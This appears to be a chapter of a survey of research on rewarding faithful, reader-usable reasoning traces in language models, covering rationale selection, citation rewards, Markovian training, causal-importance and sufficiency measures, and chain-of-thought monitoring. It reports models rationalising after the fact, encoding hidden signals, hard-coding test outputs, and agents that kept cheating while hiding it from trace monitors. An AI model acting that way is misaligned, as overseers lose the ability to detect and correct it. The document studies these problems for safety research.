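On RACE, the learned agent's sentences persuaded people about as much as sentences chosen by other people, and more than the search agent's did. Each agent was most convincing to the judge it had targeted, but its evidence also influenced other judge models. On RACE, these judges chose the answer defended by the best learned agents more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% when they saw no evidence.

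Transfer is a good test for collusion because a code works only for those who know it. If a comma means "negative" to one judge because of how it was trained with its selector, the comma should mean nothing to a person or to a judge with different training. Liu, Niu and colleagues' random fragments failed such a test. The judge trained on them was 95% accurate, while the outsider was 58% accurate. The test is weaker if the judges are alike, and two models trained on similar data may share quirks, so transfer to people is more convincing than transfer to another model.

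Transfer does not show that the answer is true. On RACE, a sentence from the learned agent raised the chance that people would choose a given wrong answer from 15.8% to 31.1%. The agents' evidence persuaded people even though it was purely post hoc, since each agent received its answer in advance.

Perez and colleagues partly made up for this by letting the agents compete. When every agent contributed sentences for its own answer, people read about a fifth of the passage and answered up to 73.2% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% after reading all of it and 52.5% after reading none. But the competition to persuade may not be what helped. The agents that produced the 73.2% result looked for sentences whose words resembled their answer, and people did as well (73.5%) with sentences that other people had picked without defending any answer. On DREAM, people scored 83.8% with sentences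 from agents that used a smaller BERT judge, but only 75.0% when the agents used a larger and more accurate one. That was worse than the 79.1% they scored with the sentences most similar to the question.

### Rewards for citing retrieved documents

Language models often answer questions from retrieved documents, and developers can reward them for citing the right ones. This resembles selective rationalisation, except that the judge may see much more than the selected passages. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a plan, list the documents it would rely on, reason from them and then answer. Their judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw the question, the retrieved documents, the reasoning and the answer. Because it saw more than the evidence, it could approve a weak argument for leading to a plausible answer.

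The judge made four yes-or-no checks: whether the reasoning followed the plan, whether it cited only the listed documents, whether those documents supported its claims, and whether the answer followed from it. The average became one part of the reward. A program scored the other parts by checking the format, comparing the answer with the correct one, and comparing the cited documents with a list of those that contained the evidence. For citations, an exact match scored 1, any partial overlap scored 0.5, and no overlap scored 0. A model that cited every document would therefore still get half the credit for citations.

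A 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents, rose from 35.8% to 53.1%. The share of traces that the judge rated consistent overall rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. Without the judge's part of the reward, the figures were 51.5% and 82.0%, so most of the improvement came from the parts that a program could check. The judge's part helped in all 12 comparisons with this model, by just under two points on average. However, the same judge also gave the final consistency scores, so the model may partly have learned to write traces that this judge rates highly.

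Two annotators repeated the four checks on 500 MuSiQue traces and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. The judge was less reliable at catching failures. It passed 33 of the 113 traces that people found had cited documents outside the declared list or cited none. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the documents and within the trace, and do not claim that the trace reveals how the model computed its answer.

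Lists of the right documents are expensive to produce. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model without them. Its task was to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and to quote the relevant passages. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, in two ways, with only the correct verdicts as labels. The first method used the verdicts alone. The second, like STaR, used reasoning that reached the right verdict, choosing for each question the response whose quotations best matched the contract's wording.

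The researchers used a program instead of a judge. It compared the verdict with the record and looked for the quoted text in the contract. This catches invented quotations, but it can't distinguish the right clause from a real one that has nothing to do with the verdict. On 70.6% of the training questions, the remaining responses tied on this check. When the researchers later compared the chosen responses with passages marked by experts, they found that the check had raised agreement only from 0.675 to 0.694, where 1 is perfect.

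The next table shows the results on new contracts. Agreement with the experts is an F1 score, which falls if the model quotes irrelevant passages or misses relevant ones.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Agreement with experts | Quotations found word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Trained on bare verdicts | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| Trained on selected responses | 79.7% | 0.556 | 70.1% |

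The model trained on bare verdicts saw no quotations in that training, yet its quotations improved as much as the other model's. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that it already knew how to find relevant passages. A model quotes nothing when it decides that a contract doesn't mention something, so correcting a wrong verdict of this kind can lead it to produce a quotation. If that happened here, the quotations and the verdict depend on each other. But most of the improvement in verdicts came on statements that the contracts really didn't mention, which the agreement score leaves out, so this may not explain the whole gain. The experiment covers one type of document and one training run for each method, so it cannot settle which method is better.

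A model's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. GPT-5.2, a commercial model that the researchers did not train, gave the right verdict 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the untrained Qwen model, but both scored 0.493 for agreement with the experts on evidence.

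## Making the model answer from its reasoning alone

Lei and colleagues' judge saw only the words that a selector picked from a review. The same restriction applies to a model that writes its own reasoning if the question is removed before it answers, leaving it only the reasoning trace to work from. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train models this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The title refers to Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the present state, which here is the trace. The researchers revised the method considerably before publishing it in 2026.

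### The reward and its restraints

Let x be the question, z the trace and y the right answer. The model being trained reads x and writes z. The software then removes x, and the same model gives a probability to y after reading only z. A frozen copy of the original model also writes a trace, z₀, and predicts y from it. The reward is

R = ln p(y | z) − ln p₀(y | z₀)

where p is the trained model's probability and p₀ the frozen copy's. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% earns as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so the model gets credit for small improvements on hard questions. Subtracting the frozen copy's score stops the model from earning a high reward just because the answer was easy to guess.

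In the final version, subtracting the frozen trace's score no longer affects what the model learns. The algorithm samples many traces for the same question and standardises their rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. All the traces in a batch share the same frozen trace, so its score cancels out, though the difference still shows how far the model has improved on its starting point.

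The model also has a fixed number of tokens for its trace. Viteri and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. A tight limit should force the model to keep only what matters for the answer.

The last restraint is a penalty, with a weight of 0.1, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. This divergence grows as the trained model becomes more likely to produce text that the original would rarely have written. The penalty is meant to keep the traces in ordinary language.

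### One sum through one training step

One training question asked Llama 3.1 8B for the sum of fifteen numbers, starting 1 + 47 + 35 and ending in 78. Near the end of training, the model wrote out a running total (48, 83, 141 and so on) and correctly finished with "The answer is 761". The frozen copy wrote general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups of two or three, and ran out of tokens before adding anything.

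Suppose the batch contained three traces and the frozen copy's trace gave 761 a probability of 0.001. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Trace | Probability of 761 | Reward | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total that reaches 761 | 0.9 | 6.80 | 1.27 |
| Running total with a slip that reaches 751 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
| General advice | 0.001 | 0 | −1.17 |

If the frozen copy had given 761 a probability of 0.1 instead, every reward would fall by the same amount and the last column would not change.

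The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the first trace more probable and the third less probable, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It also makes the model better at predicting 761 from the traces, because the reader and the writer are the same network. In the 2024 version, the reader was a frozen copy of the original model, and only the writer was trained.

### Results

The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K and SVAMP contain math word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects. The last column is for a version trained the same way but allowed to see the question when it answers.

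| Task | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Fifteen-number sums | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowers scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but the drop is 13 points on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K. On the other three tasks, the differences are within the margin of error.

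Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but it barely improved on the sums (0.0% to 0.5%). The results also depended on the training algorithm. When the researchers compared Llama's rewards with a running average of past rewards instead of with the rest of the batch, accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP fell to zero.

The gains probably overstate how much the models learned about the subjects. Llama's starting score on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an untuned Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 86.2% of 500 ARC-Challenge questions when it could see them. Much of the rise from 36.1% to 79.9% therefore probably comes from the model learning to convey, in a short text, what it could already work out.

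### What the answer's dependence on the trace establishes

Viteri and colleagues corrupted the traces by deleting characters, replacing them at random or cutting text from either end. This generally lowered the probability of the right answer more in models trained without the question than in matching models trained with it. Arithmetic was an exception, perhaps because a model needs its running total for a long sum even when the numbers are in its input.

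The larger drop shows that the restriction works, but it is to be expected, because a model that cannot see the question has nothing else to use when its trace is damaged. The test also can't distinguish a trace that derives the answer from one that merely states it, because damaging either would hurt the prediction.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three conditions for faithful reasoning that make this problem precise. The trace should leave little uncertainty about the answer (sufficiency). Once the trace is known, the question should add almost nothing (completeness). And changing the trace should change the answer (necessity). With H for entropy and I for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, the first two are

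H(y | z) is low, and I(x ; y | z) ≈ 0

A trace that says only "The answer is 761" meets the first two conditions, because it leaves no uncertainty for the question to resolve. It also meets the third if the model copies its answer from the trace. All three conditions can therefore hold even when the model chose its answer before writing the trace.

The length limit does little to stop the model from putting the answer in its trace, because an answer is usually much shorter than a trace. In the 2024 version, the researchers acknowledge that their argument for a bottleneck requires the predicted text to be longer than the trace, since the model could otherwise put the answer straight into it. They used short answers anyway, for practical reasons. They reported that the model did not learn to answer directly, but also that up to 90% of its traces for sums contained the right answer. Early in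 training, cutting just the last 10% of a trace began to hurt predictions, and they suggest that the answer, or the step before it, tends to be there. In the final version's example, Llama wrote 761 and filled its remaining tokens with a remark about how to add.

If a trace includes the answer, the reader can skip the derivation, so some other schemes delete the stated answer before anyone predicts from the trace. Stating the answer isn't a fault in itself, because a derivation normally ends in its answer.

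The model can also copy the question into its reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the model has to find the difference in weight. Llama's trace repeated both facts, divided 120 by 10, subtracted 12 from 120 and stated the answer, 108. The reader could have copied the 108 or solved the problem again from the restated facts, without using the steps in between. When Llama had to predict how a Wikipedia article on cell death would continue, its trace included a passage labelled "Compressed text" that nearly copied the article's opening.

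### Where a settled answer is likely

Whether the model settles its answer before it reasons probably depends on the task. For long sums, the traces look like real calculation. In an example from the 2024 version, a trained Mistral 7B wrote 609 + 95 = 694, which is 10 too low, then added the remaining numbers correctly to reach 814 instead of 824. The error would be unlikely to carry through to the total if the model were justifying an answer it already had.

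Science questions are different because the untuned Llama can usually answer them without its written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced its traces on ARC-Challenge with dots, only 13.6% of its answers changed. If the model knows that the answer is B, the reader can predict B about equally well from "The answer is B" and from a page of explanation that ends in the same words. The KL penalty may even favour the page of explanation, because the original model would have written it whether or not it had anything to do with the model's choice.

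Viteri and colleagues say they aim for informativeness rather than faithfulness. In the 2024 version of their paper, they nevertheless claimed that the method ensures a trace is "not merely an ex-post rationalization". In the final version, they concede that a trace could still be post-hoc. Researchers could measure how often this happens by probing the trained models just before they start writing, as Cox and colleagues did with ordinary models.

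### Whether a hidden code could form

A model could also hide the answer in its choice of words, like the selector Chang and colleagues imagined, which used a comma to mean "negative". Viteri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because of the KL penalty and because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find some solutions more easily than others. The second reason is plausible because the model can already read a plain statement of the answer but would have to learn a code from scratch.

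The KL penalty may be too weak to stop the model from hiding its answer in its choice of words. Suppose the original model is equally likely to start a sentence with "Next" or "Then", and the trained model starts with "Next" when the answer is yes and "Then" when it is no. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.069 at a weight of 0.1. If a reader knew the code and would otherwise have been guessing, its confidence in the answer would rise from 50% to 100%, which would raise the reward by 0.69. Standardising the rewards changes their scale, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the penalty for such a code would be small relative to the gain in reward. The researchers did not test a training variant without the penalty, so its effect on codes is unknown.

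Their better evidence is that other models could use the traces. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its traces also became more useful to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. Llama could also use Mistral's traces for Wikipedia text. The traces therefore can't depend entirely on a code that only the model that wrote them can use.

But a trace could still contain a code that gives extra help to the model that wrote it. Comparing how much each trace helps its writer and an outside reader of similar ability would give some idea of the size of this extra help. This check matters more for the final version, because its reader is no longer frozen. Transfer to other models also doesn't show that they followed the reasoning, since any of them could copy an answer stated in the trace. Viteri and colleagues used transfer between models as a substitute for testing whether people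 could predict the answers from the traces.

### Hiding the question without deleting it

Wang and colleagues warn that requiring the trace alone to determine the answer from the start may produce traces that "simply reveal the answer". They prefer to leave the question in place and block the model's access to it while it writes the answer. They do this by setting the attention from the answer to the question to zero. Attention is the mechanism by which each new token draws on the activations of previous tokens. For multiple-choice tasks, their method leaves the answer options visible.

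They also train the model on traces that argue for a wrong answer, on questions with a misleading hint, and on traces with the question removed. In each case, the model has to give the answer that the trace supports. On ARC-Challenge, this training alone raised the share of answers that changed in the dots test only from 13.6% to 14.0%. Blocking attention alone raised it to 56.0% but lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.4%. With both, 62.4% of answers changed and accuracy was 86.8%.

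Wang and colleagues report that blocking attention to the question gives better accuracy and faithfulness scores than deleting it. However, the model formed the activations for the trace while it could see the question, so they can contain information that the written words do not, as the researchers acknowledge. An answer the model settled on early could reach the end through those activations without appearing in the text. With deletion, the answer at least has to pass through words that somebody else can read.

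Jia and colleagues block attention only while the algorithm updates the weights. The model can still attend to the question when it generates text, both in training and in use, but the updates can't directly strengthen a shortcut from question to answer. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B using arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its traces seldom contained those guesses. With attention blocked during updates, the traces contained the guess much more often.

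They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair code, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Its traces almost never showed the table after ordinary training, but often did after training with blocked attention. The model still cheated, but a person could now often see this by reading the trace.

These measures count a trace as open if it contains the guessed number or the code for the table. A model that follows the professor gives the professor's number as its answer, so a trace that states the answer early would also count. Some of the improvement may come from models writing their answers into their traces. This helps someone looking for cheating but does not show that the rest of the trace led to the answer.

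## Rewarding reasoning that a reader can use and the model does use

Markovian training makes a model depend on its trace by removing the question. Developers can also keep the question, measure how much the model depends on its trace, and add the result to the reward. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues try this with two measures. Causal importance is how much the model's answer changes when its trace is cut short. Sufficiency is whether a separate model can get the answer from the trace alone.

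A trace can have either property without the other. If a model can produce an answer without a trace but writes out a complete proof of it, the trace is sufficient but has little causal importance. If the trace consists of rough notes, the answer may depend heavily on them even though no reader can follow them.

### Causal importance

Let x be the question, z a trace of T tokens, and y the answer that the model gave, right or wrong. The researchers keep only the first k tokens of the trace, make the model answer immediately, and record p_k, the probability it now gives to y. With the whole trace, this probability is p_T. They measure how far apart the two are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If

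h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p, then the divergence is

JS(p_k, p_T) = h((p_k + p_T) / 2) − (h(p_k) + h(p_T)) / 2

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Causal importance is the average over every point at which the trace could stop:

causal importance = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

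One of the questions is to solve 91a + 101 = 2103 for a. Suppose two models write the same four-step solution, but only one could have given the answer before the first step. In the table, each trace is stopped after every step instead of every token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Last step kept | Knew the answer: probability of 22 | Divergence | Did not know: probability of 22 | Divergence |
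|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 101 from both sides | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.620 |
| 91a = 2002 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.480 |
| Divide both sides by 91 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.480 |
| a = 22 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Causal importance | | 0.003 | | 0.395 |

The two traces are identical, so a reader could not tell which model needed its trace. (The paper does not give the base of its logarithms. Natural logarithms would make every divergence about 30% smaller.)

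A score near 0 may mean that the model had effectively decided on its answer before it started writing, as the researchers believe, or that it worked out the answer when the software cut off its reasoning and prompted it for one, as in the tests that replaced a trace with an ellipsis. A high score is also ambiguous because, in the second model, the largest jump comes at the step that states the answer, and would be just as large if the earlier steps were nonsense.

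### Sufficiency

To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete every exact match of the answer from the trace, which leaves z′. They then ask a judge, gpt-4o-mini, for the answer twice, once with the question and z′ and once with z′ alone. Both prompts tell the judge to follow the trace exactly, to use no outside knowledge, and to report that it found no answer if it cannot get one. If ŷ is the judge's reply,

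sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(x, z′) = ŷ(z′), and 0 otherwise

If the trace contains everything the judge needs, the judge should give the same answer whether or not it sees the question. The formula compares the judge's two replies with each other, not with the reasoner's answer or the correct one. Read literally, it would give a full score to a trace from which the judge could extract no answer either time. But vague traces scored near 0 in the experiments, so the researchers may have counted two missing answers as a failure, or the judge may have solved the problem itself whenever it saw the question.

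A trace can pass this test and still be unsound. The paper includes an example from a model after ordinary outcome training. The question asked for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. It then calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 and got 4.5. Deleting "4.5" from the trace would leave the multiplication, so a judge that followed its instructions would reach 4.5 with or without the question.

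The researchers offer this trace as an example of clearer, more detailed reasoning after training, and it does have more steps than the earlier one. The wrong shape may have the right area by luck, or the model may have fitted a triangle to an area it had already predicted. The researchers acknowledge that sufficiency is a permissive measure, and they give low scores more weight than high ones.

### How an answer leaks past deletion

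Answer leakage occurs when text given to a judge reveals a conclusion the judge is not supposed to see. If the answer is 22, deleting exact matches removes "22" but leaves "twenty-two" and "one more than 21". It also leaves "2002 divided by 91", which gives the answer away too but is a proper step in the solution. No rule about wording can reliably separate restatements of the answer from proper steps, because the last step of a good derivation nearly always determines the answer. Deletion could also remove a number the derivation needs if that number matches a short answer such as 2.

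A trace for tsumego, a type of problem from the board game Go, might leak the answer with little reasoning around it. After training with the sufficiency reward, one entire trace was "Black should capture the stone at F5." If the answer was F5, deleting exact matches of the answer would have removed it. A trace from another training run gave its move as a row and a column, which this method would have missed if the answer used letters.

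The question can also leak if the trace copies it. To prevent this, the researchers devised a stricter version of the measure that also removes paraphrases of the question.

### What outcome rewards did to reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 types of puzzle whose answers a program can score. The tasks included converting numbers between bases, rotating matrices and solving small sudokus. They avoided tasks that the untrained model always or never solved, and preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes/no questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each task, using 20,000 questions and a reward for the answer alone. They then repeated the experiment with the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 and with Llama 3.2 3B.

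With Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Scores that started low rarely improved. On a task with several matrix operations, accuracy could rise while the traces shrank to a statement of the operations the model would perform. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, Llama's trace at the end of training was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

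The researchers suspected that the models didn't need to reason in writing to solve many of these puzzles, so they trained other copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies trained to reason were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the copies that answered directly, but they were 18 points more accurate on the remaining tasks. The earlier formula for the outcome reward predicts this pattern.

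The results do not show that outcome rewards generally make reasoning worse. Causal importance and sufficiency both reliably rose on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The models were also small and limited to 1,024 tokens per trace, and the puzzles have short answers. A much larger model working for hours on a program might need its trace to complete the task.

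A different problem appears in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The sufficiency of its reasoning generally rose during training, but causal importance still ended near 0 on some tasks. When sufficiency is high but causal importance is low, the model writes an explanation that a reader can follow but that barely affects its answer, and an evidence-only judge would give that explanation full marks.

### Teaching the reasoning first

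On some tasks, Qwen2.5-3B may never have written a useful trace for the reward to strengthen. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near 0, the researchers asked a more capable model, o3-mini, to demonstrate solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen to imitate the demonstrations, but not the final answers, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

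| Demonstrations per task | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without any demonstrations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of demonstrations. Even two demonstrations stopped sufficiency from collapsing. The demonstrations gave the model a method it could carry out in writing, which the outcome reward could then strengthen.

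o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it had probably solved each puzzle in its own trace before it wrote the demonstration. The demonstrations would then be explanations after the fact, yet they taught Qwen to write reasoning that its answers depended on. An explanation that one model didn't need can still be a procedure that another model does.

### Adding the measures to the reward

Demonstrations require a more capable model that can already solve the puzzles. The researchers also tried adding one of the measures directly to the reward:

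R = outcome reward + α · sufficiency

or

R = outcome reward + β · causal importance

They never added both at once. To save computation, they calculated causal importance at ten points in each trace. Weights of α = 1 and β = 1 gave the best balance between accuracy and the two measures.

Both measures ended higher than with the outcome reward alone, and training on one generally raised the other. Final accuracy was about the same. The researchers repeated the causal-importance training three more times, with a weight of 0.8. Accuracy rose more slowly at first but again ended near that of ordinary training. They could not afford to repeat the sufficiency training because it needs paid calls to the judge. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers.

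With α = 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns 1, the same as a right answer with a trace that nobody can follow. If all of a model's attempts at a question are wrong, only the sufficiency term distinguishes them. The researchers count this as a benefit because it discourages traces made up of generalities. But it also trains the model to write orderly arguments for wrong answers.

Some of the printed traces look like the result of such practice. One model trained for sufficiency had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. It gave the string as five 1s followed by six 0s, counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, and concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two counts were equal. Three swaps are enough if any two characters can trade places. On the same type of puzzle, a model trained for causal importance filled two lists with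 three-digit numbers and gave 557 as the answer. The reward for causal importance can encourage this, because an arbitrary number is hard to predict until the model has written it.

Another model trained for causal importance had to count the 1s in the binary form of 102202527. It wrote out a binary number containing eight 1s, then reported sixteen. Its answer is much closer to the correct count, seventeen, than to the eight it wrote, so it may not have come from the written digits. The paper prints only one trace per task for each kind of training, so these examples do not show how common the faults are. Other traces in the same set are clear improvements on the originals.

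### Checks on the improvement

The stricter version of sufficiency, which removes paraphrases of the question, also rose under the joint reward, so copying the question can't explain the whole gain. As the paper describes it, this version still deals with the answer by deleting it, so the reasoning could still give the answer in other words.

The researchers also had gpt-4o-mini check the traces for concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording. Models trained with either joint reward produced steps and calculations more often than the untrained model and the model trained on demonstrations, but their wording was less varied than that of the model trained on demonstrations. Since gpt-4o-mini also supplied the judgements for the sufficiency reward, the model could have learned to write traces that gpt-4o-mini rates highly. This is less of a concern for the causal-importance reward,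 which uses no judge.

When the researchers measured sufficiency again with gpt-4.1-mini as the judge, the scores correlated at 0.97 with the original ones, and the average change during training did not differ significantly. They conclude that the measure does not depend on which strong judge they use. This is weak support for such a general claim, because both judges are small models from the same company and were given the same prompt. The two judges could easily share a tendency to follow a bad argument to its stated end, as they were prompted to do. The comparison also doesn't show that a model rewarded by one judge would score well with a judge from another company, or with a person.

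### Rewarding claims that a program can check

A judge told to follow the trace will accept a false premise. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, reward true premises instead, and use no model as a judge. They first train a model on 10,000 artificial traces about chess positions. Each trace considers three possible moves in a fixed format, with claims about captures, the likely continuation and the chance of winning. A program can then find each claim by its place in the text and compare it with the verdict of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The total reward is

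R = format + correct move + λ · Σ_k w_k r_k

where r_k is the score for claims of type k, λ sets the importance of the reasoning, and the weights w_k sum to 1. The weights shift during training towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The error is the average gap between the model's estimate of the chance of winning and Stockfish's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often the model chose the move it had rated highest.

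| Training | Best move found | Error in chance of winning | Choice matches own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

With the outcome reward alone, the model became a much better player, but its stated reasons became less accurate. In more than a quarter of positions, it played a move that it had ranked below another in its own analysis. The reward for checked claims fixed both faults without making the model's moves less accurate. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern on grade-school mathematics.

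The false triangle would fail this kind of check. But the method needs a program that can supply the correct intermediate values, and no such program exists for a medical opinion or a policy argument. The method also does not establish causal importance. A model could choose its move first and then give that move the highest chance of winning, so its choice would always match its ratings.

### The objection from monitoring

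All these methods train a model to write traces that score well, which many developers would rather avoid because they use traces to monitor their models. A second model reads what an agent writes as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works best if nothing in training has led the agent to write its trace for a reader.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models had become adept at exploiting flaws in coding tasks, and that no person could review ten thousand lines of complex code to catch them doing it. Reading the reasoning trace was a much better way to detect this reward hacking than looking at the agent's actions and output alone, even when the monitor reading it was a weaker model. OpenAI then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. Light training produced better-behaved agents, but with heavier training the agents continued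 to cheat and stopped revealing it in their traces.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this kind of oversight may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever are among the researchers who endorsed the paper.

Developers have sometimes graded reasoning traces by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had done so while training some of its models with reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect on how well monitors could read the traces. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, broadly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise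 have caused. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports similar accidents at Anthropic. One technical error exposed about 8% of the traces for Claude Mythos to the reward function and also affected two earlier models.

These accidents are some evidence that light exposure does little harm. But a reward function that merely has access to a trace may depend little on it, whereas the joint rewards give the trace as much weight as the answer.

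OpenAI has since taken a firmer position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, which proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines would prevent automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. A sufficiency reward applied to the trace would break that rule, because its judge is an automated grader that reads the trace. Measuring causal importance does not require a grader to read the trace, but rewarding it still favours some traces over others.

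### Whether the objection applies to these rewards

The monitor in OpenAI's experiment penalised agents for what they admitted. Rewards for sufficiency and causal importance do not, and in some cases they could encourage agents to admit what they did. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by returning a table of the expected outputs. A judge who follows the agent's trace can reproduce its code exactly if the trace describes the table, but will write different code if the trace describes a genuine algorithm. A reward that compared the judge's answer with the agent's would therefore favour the honest trace. The formula that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues use does not make this comparison, because it checks only whether the judge's own answers agree with each other.

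This protection disappears when the answer is short enough for many arguments to support it. The model that learned to approve Canadians' loans could write "the applicant is Canadian, so approve" or "the deficit is a minor concern, so approve". A judge would reach the same decision from either. The second version would probably also have scored well on causal importance, since that model usually followed its written argument. Neither reward would remove or reveal the bias. If the developer also used a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, training would favour the second version, which hides the bias.

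Another reply is that traces can become less informative even when nobody rewards them. Under a reward that ignored the trace, the trace's causal importance fell on nearly half the puzzle tasks, and the chess model's reasons became less accurate. Evidence from larger models is more reassuring. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models does not appear to reduce monitorability much overall, and that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Monitorability did decline somewhat on tasks where the model could manage with less reasoning, which is consistent with the puzzle results.

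*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make systems monitorable have weakened in the institute's pre-release tests of new models. Leaving the trace out of the reward may be necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. That strengthens the case for measuring traces, but not for training on the measurements.

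### Rewarding a separate explanation

Developers could avoid part of the conflict by having the model reason first in a trace that no grader sees, then write a separate explanation for the reader. The sufficiency reward would apply only to the explanation, and monitors could still read the trace.

Current models seem suited to this division, because they control their final output far better than their traces. In a study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers at OpenAI and several universities gave models instructions such as to avoid the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. Across more than 13 models, the models followed such instructions 0.1% to 36.1% of the time in the trace, with most below 10%, and 37.8% to 69.3% of the time in the final output. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word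 and then used it four more times.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers reduced this control over the trace by more than a factor of ten. That supports the case for leaving the trace alone, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request will find it harder to disguise. OpenAI studied control because a model that could reshape its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored might appear safer than it was. However, a model that can't avoid a word when asked might still stop writing it after thousands of rounds of training in which the word lowered its score, because adapting to a reward is different from following an instruction.

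Rewarding a separate explanation can encourage post-hoc rationalisation. The model has usually settled on an answer in its trace before it writes the explanation, so the reward would train it to write sufficient justifications for conclusions it has already reached. A reader who sees only the explanation is like the judge facing the clever arguer. The arrangement is safer if someone can check whether the reasons in the explanation and the trace match. It also relies on the two texts staying separate, but the same weights produce both, so a habit of giving tidy reasons in the explanation could spread to the trace.

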